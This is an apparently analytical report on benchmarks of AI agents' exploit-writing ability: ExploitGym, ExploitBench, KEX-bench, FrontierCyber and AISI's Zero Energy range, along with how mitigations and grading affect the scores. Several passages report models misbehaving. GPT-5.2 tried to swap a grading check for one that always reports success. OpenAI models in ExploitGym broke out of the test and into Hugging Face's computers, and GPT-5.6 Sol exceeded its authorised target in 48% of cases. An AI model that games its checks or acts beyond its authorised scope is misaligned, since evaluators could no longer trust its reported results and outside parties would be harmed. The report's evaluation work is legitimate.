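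The reruns covered only flaws that the model had already exploited with the mitigations off, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of exploiting each of 100 flaws will exploit about 50 in the first run. If it retries only those 50 with a new defence that has no effect, it will exploit about 25, and the defence will seem to have halved its success. Retrying the exploited flaws with the mitigations still off would show how many exploits disappear by chance, but the published table doesn't include those results.

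Chance could easily explain some of the fall from 157 exploits to 45, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Mythos Preview had 157 exploits after two hours in the original run, but 127 after two hours in a separate run with a six-hour limit, which ended with 204. The longer limit may have changed how the agent worked, but a difference of 30 suggests that the count varies from run to run when the agent attempts each flaw only once.

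Dividing the 45 exploits that still worked with the mitigations on by 898 gives 5%, but this is not Mythos Preview's success rate against defended software, because nobody tried 741 of the 898 instances with the mitigations on. A second attempt might have succeeded on a few of them.

Wang and colleagues report that, across all models, exploits still worked with mitigations on for 37 tasks in ordinary programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. These totals are the sums of the models' separate counts, so they count a flaw more than once if several models exploited it despite the mitigations.

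### Exploits of the wrong flaw

The official totals exclude the 69 times Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string through a flaw it wasn't assigned, and the 90 times GPT-5.5 did. Counting these would put the two models nearly level, at 226 and 210. Usually the agent came across a nearby flaw that gave it more power and switched to it. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another, in a few cases by sending the program many random inputs.

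Two AI judges, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, read the record of each successful run and decided which flaw the exploit had used. To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs and settled their differences. They dropped one that neither could decide, which left 58:

| Judge | Matched the human label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 of 58 | 1.00 |
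| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 58 | 0.931 |

These kappas are far above what CVSS raters achieve without calibration, probably because the question is narrow and factual. A careful reader can tell from the record whether an exploit triggers a particular piece of faulty code, but can't find a definite answer there to how hard the exploit was to write.

In both of its judging errors, Opus 4.6 credited an exploit to the assigned flaw when the exploit had used another. This matters for the best-known result because only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials, which Anthropic ran. For the other models, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs and people decided the rest. If the Claude judge wrongly accepted the same share of Mythos Preview's exploits as in the audit (2 of 28), about five of the 157 shouldn't count, which wouldn't change the ranking.

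The prompts also differed slightly between models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the tests, that all models had identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The file's effect is unknown, which is one more reason to trust comparisons of the same model with defences on and off more than comparisons between models.

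### Heelan's ladder of defences

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes an experiment that added defences in stages. Heelan gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents started with a report of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but had no advice on how to get past any of the defences.

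Every scenario had address randomisation and non-executable memory. Heelan's technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, lists the mitigations added to these. One protects the table where a program stores the addresses of library functions. Another, the shadow stack, is a copy of the program's return addresses that the hardware protects from tampering.

| Added defences | What the exploit had to do | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
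|---|---|---|---|
| Partial table protection | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full table protection | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full table protection, CFI | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full table protection, CFI, shadow stack | Open a command shell | Solved | Solved |
| Full table protection, CFI, shadow stack, sandbox | Write a file | Not run | Solved |
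| Full table protection, sandbox | Fetch a file from a server and save it | Solved | Solved |
| Full table protection, sandbox | The same, with no memory positions fixed in advance | Failed in 10 runs | Solved |

Heelan's essay counts six scenarios, while the write-up describes seven configurations. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. The essay and heise online's *AI and Security* both say that Claude managed all but two of the tasks. Heelan never ran Opus 4.5 on one of those two, the hardest scenario, because it had struggled with similar ones.

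Each model normally had ten runs per scenario and up to 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 for Opus 4.5. Most tasks took less than an hour. The fastest exploit, against the weakest defences, took GPT-5.2 about 30 minutes and 6 million tokens. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

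Those figures suggest that the number of tokens an agent uses is a more informative measure of a defence than whether an exploit survives it. All four shell-opening scenarios would count equally as successes, but token use can show that one took several times as much work as another. The eightfold increase in tokens can't be attributed to the defences alone, though, because for the hardest scenario Heelan also changed the objective, removed QuickJS's built-in access to files, raised the model's reasoning setting, doubled its token budget and stopped at the first success. *Anamnesis* also warns that ten runs are too few even to say firmly which model is better.

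Heelan points out that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents found no new general way to defeat any of the defences, but used known gaps in them, as human exploit writers normally do. The solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who suspected that professionals might know it without having written it down. According to heise online, the tasks would normally need at least one experienced specialist and preferably a team, but nobody timed a specialist on them.

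A program tested whether each exploit achieved the objective. One requirement, that the exploit rely on no fixed memory positions, was harder to test, so Heelan had the program use a language model to check it. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software behind that check with a version that always reported success. An evaluator who hadn't noticed would have wrongly recorded a bypass of the defences.

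### ExploitGym scores since the first results

Developers now publish their own ExploitGym results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave these:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

The Fable scores come from Mythos, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times in the spring, a rate of 17.5%, so the best score had more than doubled within months. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* had already reported 39.5% for a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work.

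Some of the increase comes from more generous conditions. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours, while OpenAI ran Astra and Sol without even a six-hour limit, though it says both are fast enough for this to matter little. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Z.ai reports GLM-5.3's results as task counts (105 and 130) and adjusts time limits to each model's speed, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's percentages.

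OpenAI reports one score per model, with no separate results for defences on and off, so the rise from 17.5% to 42.4% can't show whether mitigations stop a smaller share of exploits than they did in the spring.

A test of defences also depends on the agent staying inside the test. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models working on the benchmark without their usual safeguards used a zero-day in the system that supplied their software packages, then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a version of ExploitGym to check for this behaviour. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

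### Defences in combination

ExploitGym's before-and-after table reports the effect of switching on all of a domain's mitigations together, so it can't show which one stopped an exploit. Often no single mitigation is responsible. When GPT-5.4's V8 exploit failed with the defences restored, address randomisation blocked one stage and sandboxes blocked later ones. Either might have been enough alone, in which case removing only one would not have let the exploit succeed, and that defence would have looked useless.

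Two defences can also be stronger together than their separate effects suggest. There is a hint of this in Heelan's results. Both models succeeded against the shadow stack without the sandbox and against the sandbox without the shadow stack, but with both in place, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens. The shadow stack blocked the usual way of making a program carry out several operations in a row, and the sandbox blocked the shortcut of opening a shell, which takes only one operation.

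Separating such effects takes many runs. Six defences that can each be on or off make 64 combinations, and running each combination ten times at $30 a run would cost about $19,000 per model. That is less than the estimated cost of GPT-5.5's single pass through ExploitGym, but it would test only one flaw.

The tests also leave out some of the most important defences. ExploitGym has no Windows, iOS or Android targets, so it can't test most of the boundaries on Microsoft's list. Its V8 tasks run the engine outside Chrome. Lee and Brumley's benchmark keeps V8's default protections on, as Epoch AI notes, but it also covers only one program.

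None of these experiments has a defender monitoring the target. Heelan regards exploit writing as unusually well suited to AI agents because they can do it offline, where a mistake only uses up tokens. But a real exploit may get only one attempt, as Cheng and colleagues note. Some mitigations provide much of their protection by making attacks unreliable, so a test that allows repeated failures will underestimate their effect.

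## Benchmarks that grade partial progress

ExploitGym gives an agent no credit unless its exploit runs code on the target, so an agent that controlled the program's memory and lacked only the last step gets the same zero as one that never found the flawed code. Other benchmarks require much less. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that for memory flaws, success usually means triggering a crash that a testing tool can detect. An agent that can only crash a program then gets the same mark as one that could take it over.

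A crash usually only lets an attacker stop a program, while full control lets the attacker use everything the program can reach. Brumley, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, says that people typically need years of specialised training to get from a crash to full control. Milestone grading gives separate marks for the steps in between.

### The 16 checks in ExploitBench

ExploitBench is the most detailed example. Lee and Brumley chose 41 bugs from the V8 team's list of bugs known to have been exploited, leaving out any that needed the rest of Chrome. The agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the bug, the patch, copies of V8 before and after the patch, and debugging tools. It gets no internet access or example exploit, and V8's normal defences stay on.

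Each model gets three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns in each. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day, and a spending limit would penalise one with expensive tokens.

They divide the route to full control into 16 checks in five tiers:

| Tier | Checks | What the agent has to achieve | How a program verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
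| 5 | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed | A special copy of V8 records which lines ran |
| 4 | 3 | Make V8 misbehave, for example by crashing | The grader looks for memory errors and compares the flawed copy with the patched one |
| 3 | 4 | Locate and forge V8's objects, and read and change memory inside the sandbox | The exploit has to find or change random values |
| 2 | 5 | Find three hidden regions of memory, and read and change memory outside the sandbox | The same kind of test, outside the sandbox |
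| 1 | 2 | Choose where the program jumps, and run the attacker's own code | The program has to jump to a random address, and the code has to pass a random word to the operating system |

The grader repeats the exploit tests three times with new random values and memory layouts, and an exploit has to pass all three. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses and got no credit for them, because the addresses had changed by the next round. No person or language model judges the result, so two gradings of the same exploit should agree. Requiring all three passes gives too little credit to exploits that work only some of the time. The grader also rejects some real exploits, such as those whose final action happens in a different thread of the program.

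An agent can submit unlimited attempts during a run, and it keeps credit for every check it passes. If it runs its own code, it gets all 16 marks, even if it hasn't passed the other checks. Lee and Brumley argue that this is fair because a real exploit can skip some intermediate steps, and anyone who can run code can in practice do everything lower on the ladder.

### Where models stopped in May 2026

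The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model passed at least one check in a tier in any of its three runs. The last column counts only code execution.

| Model | Tier 5: reached the code | Tier 4: misbehaviour | Tier 3: inside the sandbox | Tier 2: outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
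| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic ran its own models, including Mythos Preview, which was not public, and Lee and Brumley checked the records.

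A test that counted only code execution would have scored all eight public models at zero. With the tiers, four of the models can be seen to have rarely or never turned a crash into a controllable ability, while the other four did so on 10 to 16 bugs but almost never got out of the sandbox. A crash test would also miss some differences between models. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made V8 misbehave on nearly the same number of bugs, but Gemini gained abilities inside the sandbox on four more bugs than Opus did.

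Cheng and colleagues call the sandbox escape a "capability cliff". It was also the hardest step for Mythos Preview, which escaped on 21 of the 35 bugs where it had gained abilities inside the sandbox (60%). It then ran code on 18 of those 21 (86%). Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary within the ladder, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it had already escaped.

GPT-5.5 came closest among the public models. On one bug it passed every check except code execution, and it passed that one too when Lee and Brumley ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two of 41 bugs in the paper's main results, and on ten in its best configuration on Lee and Brumley's website in June, which was Codex with coaching. Bugcrowd's figure of around half is far too high.

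### Bug classes and coaching

The public models did best on bugs in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another while handling WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Several models turned these bugs into abilities inside the sandbox, but none did so with bugs in the compiler that translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. Lee and Brumley explain that a WebAssembly bug usually involves a small amount of code in one place, while a compiler bug requires following several rounds of optimisation and knowing when each function gets compiled.

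A compiler bug also tends to produce incorrect machine code without crashing, so the tier 4 checks can miss it. Failing those checks on a compiler bug is therefore weaker evidence that an agent lacks skill than failing them on a WebAssembly bug.

Mythos Preview's 18 successes were six WebAssembly bugs, three from the compiler family and nine from an older group. Lee and Brumley conclude that the class of bug matters much less once a model is strong enough. The evidence for this is thin because half of the successes come from a group defined by its age rather than by bug type, though the conclusion may be right.

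Coaching consisted of automatic reminders, sent when the agent went 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used 75% of its turns, and when it tried to stop early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 improved from 13 bugs to 22 at tier 3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Gemini's drop is weak evidence of its skill, because failed connections to Google's model ended about three times as many coached runs early as uncoached ones. An independent version of Lee and Brumley's benchmark, built for the testing framework Inspect AI, records such failures as errors by default, so they don't count as low scores.

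With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on more bugs (27 instead of 21) but ran code on fewer (16 instead of 18). Cheng and colleagues report that it ran code on 21 different bugs across the two conditions, so it must have done so on 13 bugs in both, five only without coaching and three only with it. Even when each condition combines three runs, the highest tier a model reaches on a bug can change a good deal from one set of attempts to the next.

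### Saturation in September

Four months later, the benchmark was too easy for the best model. OpenAI reported scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

OpenAI combined the results of five attempts per bug, so a perfect score means only that Astra ran code at least once on every bug. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would still have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%, if the attempts were independent.

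OpenAI warns that Astra may also have learned about these old bugs in training. In one task, Astra had the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different bug from the same set, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run code. This case is strong evidence that Lee and Brumley's checks need a separate judge to confirm that an exploit used the assigned bug, although Lee and Brumley argue that they don't. The judge is needed at least in the higher tiers, where the checks test what the exploit can do and not which bug it used.

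OpenAI also built a version from 20 high-severity V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI gives these scores:

| Model | Original 41 bugs | 20 recent bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

It is tempting to blame the whole drop on memorised exploits, but the two versions differ in several other ways:

- The new score counts only code execution. This lowers Sol's score, because Sol no longer gets marks for partial progress. It can't explain Astra's drop, because Astra had run code on all 41 of the older bugs.
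- The new score appears to be an average over attempts. Astra's 39% of 20 bugs would be 7.8 bugs, which can't be a count of bugs exploited at least once.
- People had already exploited the bugs on the original list. OpenAI says some of the recent ones may not allow code execution at all under the test's conditions.
- Agents had to attack official releases of Chrome as well as V8.

The turn limit also affected scores. Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when OpenAI ran it with fewer limits. In May, Lee and Brumley had argued that reasoning, not the number of turns, held back the public models, since failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. Sol's result is a reason to doubt that this holds for stronger models.

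The new version separates the two models much more clearly. Sol scored more than three-quarters as high as Astra on the original version, but on the recent bugs Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol. When Sol ran with fewer limits, Astra still succeeded more than three times as often. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

### Five outcomes in the kernel

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic verification to operating-system kernels. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks (25 on Linux and 20 on Windows) based on 40 known vulnerabilities. Each task specifies one of five outcomes. The agent doesn't have to take over the whole machine, and a program checks whether it achieved exactly that outcome.

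Jang and colleagues tested 11 pairings of a model with a coding tool such as Claude Code, Codex or the open-source OpenCode. Every pairing attempted each task twice, once with only a description and the patch, and once with a reference proof of concept as well. The limit was 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. Adding up the results of all the pairings gives these success rates:

| Outcome | System | Tasks | Without a proof of concept | With one |
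|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal where the kernel's code is in memory | Linux | 9 | 9 of 99 (9%) | 19 of 99 (19%) |
| Make the kernel jump to a chosen address | Linux | 6 | 13 of 66 (20%) | 26 of 66 (39%) |
| Read a planted value from kernel memory | Linux | 6 | 6 of 66 (9%) | 17 of 66 (26%) |
| Overwrite a planted value in kernel memory | Linux | 4 | 6 of 44 (14%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Write a chosen value to a chosen address | Windows | 20 | 3 of 220 (1%) | 33 of 220 (15%) |

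The best pairing, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, solved 15 of the 45 tasks without a proof of concept and 31 with one. These models are weaker than those OpenAI tested in September, so the results don't show how hard the tasks are for current agents.

The proof of concept helped with every outcome, but most attempts that had one still failed. Triggering the flaw was often the easier part. Without a proof of concept, GPT-5.4 in Codex caused a confirmed fault in 17 of the 25 Linux tasks and achieved the required outcome in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code caused faults in 15 and succeeded in seven. A benchmark that stopped at the crash would have ranked GPT-5.4 higher. (With one attempt per task, a difference of two successes could easily be luck.)

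Jang and colleagues tested their Linux checker on 108 cases, including attempts to fool it, and ran each three times. The checker gave the right answer every time. They don't report an equivalent test of the Windows checker, which uses a debugger to confirm that the chosen value is at the chosen address.

Results also varied between runs. When GPT-5.4 in Codex repeated the 25 Linux tasks five more times with proofs of concept, it solved between 8 and 13 in each run, or about ten (41%) on average. It solved 21 (84%) at least once across the five runs, so the same performance could be reported as either percentage. Astra's two ExploitBench scores could differ partly for this reason, if the lower one is an average over attempts.

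### Effect, effort and the order of the steps

Lee and Brumley order their tiers by impact, meaning what the attacker can do after reaching each one. According to Bugcrowd, defenders typically respond to a crash by requesting a fix, but they don't treat it as a high priority. The fix becomes a high priority if the attacker can read and write memory outside the sandbox, and full control calls for an immediate patch. In that respect, the tiers resemble a severity scale more than a difficulty scale.

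In the May results, greater impact did go with greater difficulty, as no model passed checks on more bugs in a higher tier than in a lower one. But an exploit usually needs the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so the number of bugs would tend to fall from tier to tier even if each new step were easy.

KEX-bench sets each outcome as a separate task, and its results don't fully follow the order of Lee and Brumley's ladder. The ladder puts controlling a jump in the top tier and finding hidden memory regions in the tier below, but agents made the Linux kernel jump to a chosen address about twice as often as they revealed where its code was. The two sets of kernel tasks mostly use different flaws, so this doesn't prove that controlling a jump is easier. Jang and colleagues decline to rank the outcomes by difficulty because each appears on only one operating system, and agents had different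 tools and access to source code on the two systems.

The order can even change for a single model. With proofs of concept, Sonnet 4.6 running in OpenCode controlled the jump in all six tasks but failed all nine tasks that required revealing the kernel's location. In Claude Code, it solved five of the six jump tasks and six of the nine location tasks.

Averaging the 16 checks is also a problem because it gives every check equal weight. A model gets two marks for reaching the patched code, which takes little more than reading the patch, and tier 2 is worth five marks only because Lee and Brumley defined five checks for it. A model that runs code on 18 bugs and only reaches the patched code on the other 23 would score 51%. A model that passes eight checks on every bug but never runs code would score 50%, even though the first model is much more dangerous.

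The average also depends on how the runs are combined. In mid-May, the leaderboard showed Mythos Preview with 9.55 of 16 marks without coaching, or 60% (Lee and Brumley's figure at the time). A June copy showed 68%, probably because it combined the best results from the three runs instead of averaging them. Epoch AI plots the average across runs, so its chart and OpenAI's figures use different measures.

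Measures of effort don't support treating the tiers as equal steps either. On Lee and Brumley's website, the cheapest result cost $0.32 at tier 4 and $5 at tier 3. The cheapest results at tiers 2 and 1 both cost $14, because the same GPT-5.5 run in Codex achieved both. The lowest cost therefore didn't rise between tiers 2 and 1, although the website describes a roughly tenfold increase per tier.

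Lee and Brumley say that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own averages for Mythos Preview rise by nearly equal amounts. The model first passed a tier 5 check after 63 turns, a tier 3 check after 139 and a tier 2 check after 206. However, the later averages include only the runs that got that far, which probably involved easier bugs.

The same step can also take very different amounts of work on different bugs. Mythos Preview's successful results at tier 1 cost an estimated $72 to $360 per run. Public exploits for CVE-2023-6702, which Astra failed to exploit in one task, depended on luck, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the plan behind Mythos Preview's exploit with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview's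 exploit still earned the same 16 marks as any other successful exploit.

Lee and Brumley designed the ladder to find where agents stop, and it does that well. They included only steps that a program can verify unambiguously, so two graders should agree on the tier an exploit reached. They left out work that can take an exploit developer a long time, such as making an exploit reliable when the target's exact version is unknown, avoiding detection, and keeping access after the first success.

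## Predicted difficulty tested on real and hardened systems

Lee and Brumley could grade partial progress because they knew which flaw each agent had been given. When an agent attacks an up-to-date phone or a well-defended network, nobody knows in advance which flaw, if any, will let it in, so the grader has to predict the difficulty from general facts about the target. In the autumn of 2026, AI models attempted a benchmark and a cyber range of this kind, and the results did not match what the builders expected.

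### How FrontierCyber predicts difficulty

Irregular won't give a challenge a SOLVE score if the rater doesn't know the solution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of such challenges. An agent faces a real system, such as a phone, a database or an image library, and must reach a stated objective, such as reading the phone's messages. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and doesn't tell the agent where to look. Every model starts with the same access, tools, information and budget, and proves success by retrieving a secret value it can get only by reaching the objective.

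Before any model runs, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from properties such as:

- the programming language, how complex and readable the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach
- how closely security researchers have already examined the system, and how often they have found flaws in it
- the agent's starting privileges and the interfaces open to it
- the number of flaws an attack would probably have to combine, and the strength of the mitigations in the way.

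The predictions sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. For a phone or other device, the rater first scores the nearest piece of ordinary software, such as the browser if the attack arrives as a link. The rater then applies multipliers for the attack's entry route, its objective and the device's settings. Irregular's description omits the multipliers and the weight of each property, so an outsider couldn't reproduce a score.

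Some of these properties are ambiguous evidence. If researchers have found 50 flaws in a program, the code may be so poor that many more remain, or the researchers may have already removed most of the easy ones.

After a run, Irregular compares the prediction with what the model did. Experts review the attack with help from an AI scoring agent and credit partial progress. On one phone, for example, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on a phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model probably got past the browser's restrictions. Irregular accepts that any single prediction may be wrong, so it judges a model by its results across the whole set.

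The difficulty of attacking a real product also changes over time. A patch can close the only way in, and a published flaw can turn a search for a zero-day into an N-day exercise. Irregular therefore ties each result to a snapshot, a dated version of the challenges, software, settings and scoring rules. It treats two models as comparable only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. Runs in June and September aren't comparable even on the same snapshot, because someone may have published a useful technique in between. This rule makes long-term trends hard to measure, since a Hard challenge in one snapshot may not be as hard as one in the next.

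### The results in September 2026

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges from one snapshot. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success did not consistently fall from each band to the next, as it should have if the predictions were good. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. As predicted, though, Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on any others, and neither model solved an Elite one.

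Chance could explain why Astra had a higher success rate on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges each band contained, but even with 100 in each, chance alone would produce a gap of nine points or more almost one time in five. The Hard challenges are still unlikely to have been much harder for Astra. With 100 in each band, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points lower on Hard to about 22 points higher.

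The zero success rates on Elite challenges are hard to interpret without knowing how many Elite challenges there were. Sol solved 34 challenges and its success rate was no higher than about 17% in any band, so there must have been at least 195 challenges outside the Elite band and at most 31 in it. Zero successes on 31 challenges would be strong evidence that Elite challenges are harder than Hard ones, but if there were only five, Astra would have had an 8% chance of missing them all even at its Hard success rate.

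### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Several explanations fit these figures, and more than one could be true:

- The predictions may simply be poor. General facts about a system can suggest how well its makers protect it, but a carefully built product can still contain one careless mistake.
- Some challenges may have no solution, since Irregular plants no flaws. If about a quarter of the Medium challenges were impossible and Astra solved the rest at its Hard rate, it would have solved about 30% of the band, as it did.
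- The properties may predict difficulty for people better than for models. Researchers' scrutiny removes the flaws that people are good at finding, and may leave others that a model can find.
- The bands may contain different kinds of target. The benchmark mixes phones with ordinary software, and the latest versions with old ones that have known flaws. If the Hard band happened to include more known flaws, success there would be higher.
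- The test conditions may have removed part of the difficulty. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally have contained it. If the prediction didn't fully allow for that, the band was too high.

Testing these explanations would require the result, target type and defences for each challenge. Irregular has published only the totals for each band and a few case studies.

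One of those case studies covers a zero-day in a widely used open-source database. Astra found the flaw and wrote an exploit that ran code with the privileges of the database server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest. The finding was serious, but Irregular doesn't say which band the challenge was in, so even a reader who trusts the bands can't tell how difficult Irregular expected it to be.

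FrontierCyber at least leaves room to measure stronger models, unlike Irregular's older, narrower challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, on which Astra's average success rate was 100%.

### Zero Energy

Irregular concluded in September that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had repeatedly broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protection than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI had deliberately left no way into Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, a weakly defended network.

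The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as belonging to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research sections each have a separate Windows system for accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines monitors for attacks.

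The agent began with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator but gave it no advice on how to do so.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

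Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, but this counts only runs that finished, so the model may be less reliable than the figure suggests.

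The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents work this way in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A mistake in the router's configuration also made the attack easier than AISI had intended. It let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services, including the servers that control accounts, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Measuring how much easier this made the attack would require running the models again with the router fixed. Sol may have had the same shortcut, but it still did not succeed.

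Other conditions helped the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the attacks. One group of Windows protections, including a feature that guards stored login secrets, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked the security updates issued since September.

The network also differed from most companies' networks in being small and having no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A larger, messier network might have been easier to break into, because old systems and careless users often give attackers a way in, but cloud security tools might have made it harder.

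### What the experts misjudged

AISI's expectation is hard to score as a forecast because de Zoete gave no date or probability. It also depended on separate judgements of how hard the network was to attack and how quickly models would improve. Sol's failures suggest that the network was hard for an earlier model. AISI may have judged the defences fairly well but underestimated the speed of progress, or the router may have made an otherwise reasonable forecast wrong.

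Irregular's bands only have to rank challenges by difficulty, which doesn't require guessing how fast models improve. The ranking mostly failed for the three lower bands. I expect ranking to be easier than predicting improvement, so this failure is more worrying for a difficulty scale than AISI's surprise.

The builders of a target can also misjudge its difficulty, because they know which defences they installed but not the easiest way around them. The router shows that they may not even know all the conditions of their own test. One benchmark and one range can't show how often experts make such mistakes, but they justify checking a predicted difficulty against results before relying on it.

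### Estimating difficulty from who solves what

Another approach is to give many tasks to many solvers and infer each task's difficulty from who solves it. Item response models, which come from the study of how people perform on tests, do this systematically. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each solver an ability a and each task a difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

A solver whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. For three invented models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, the formula predicts these success rates:

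| Task difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

In practice, nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand. A program searches for the values that best explain the recorded successes and failures.

Suppose the weakest model solves one new task in 27 of 100 attempts, and the strongest solves a different new task equally often. The tasks have the same failure rate, but the first has a difficulty of 1 and the second a difficulty of 3. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also argues that difficulty should depend on the capability of the models that solve or fail a task, not just on how many fail. The Rasch model can order tasks differently from their failure rates only if different models tried different tasks. If every model attempts every task equally often,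 only the distances between tasks change.

The Rasch model assumes that one number can describe a solver's ability. A solver's odds are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Under this assumption, the ratio between two solvers' odds should be the same on every task. In the invented example, the strongest model's odds are about 7.4 times the weakest's in every row. In FrontierCyber, Astra's odds were about 10 times Sol's on Easy challenges, 2.4 times on Medium ones and 3.1 times on Hard ones.

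That looks like evidence against a single scale of ability, but impossible challenges could also produce it. If half the Hard challenges had no solution, Astra's odds on the other half would be about seven times Sol's. Mixing trivial and nearly impossible challenges in one band can also shrink the odds ratio.

A more flexible version of the model multiplies a − d by a third number, which measures how sharply the task separates strong solvers from weak ones. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses this version, notes that a task on which this number is zero gives an evaluator no information. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form but uses the logarithm of human working time instead of an estimated difficulty.

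### Item response models in security testing

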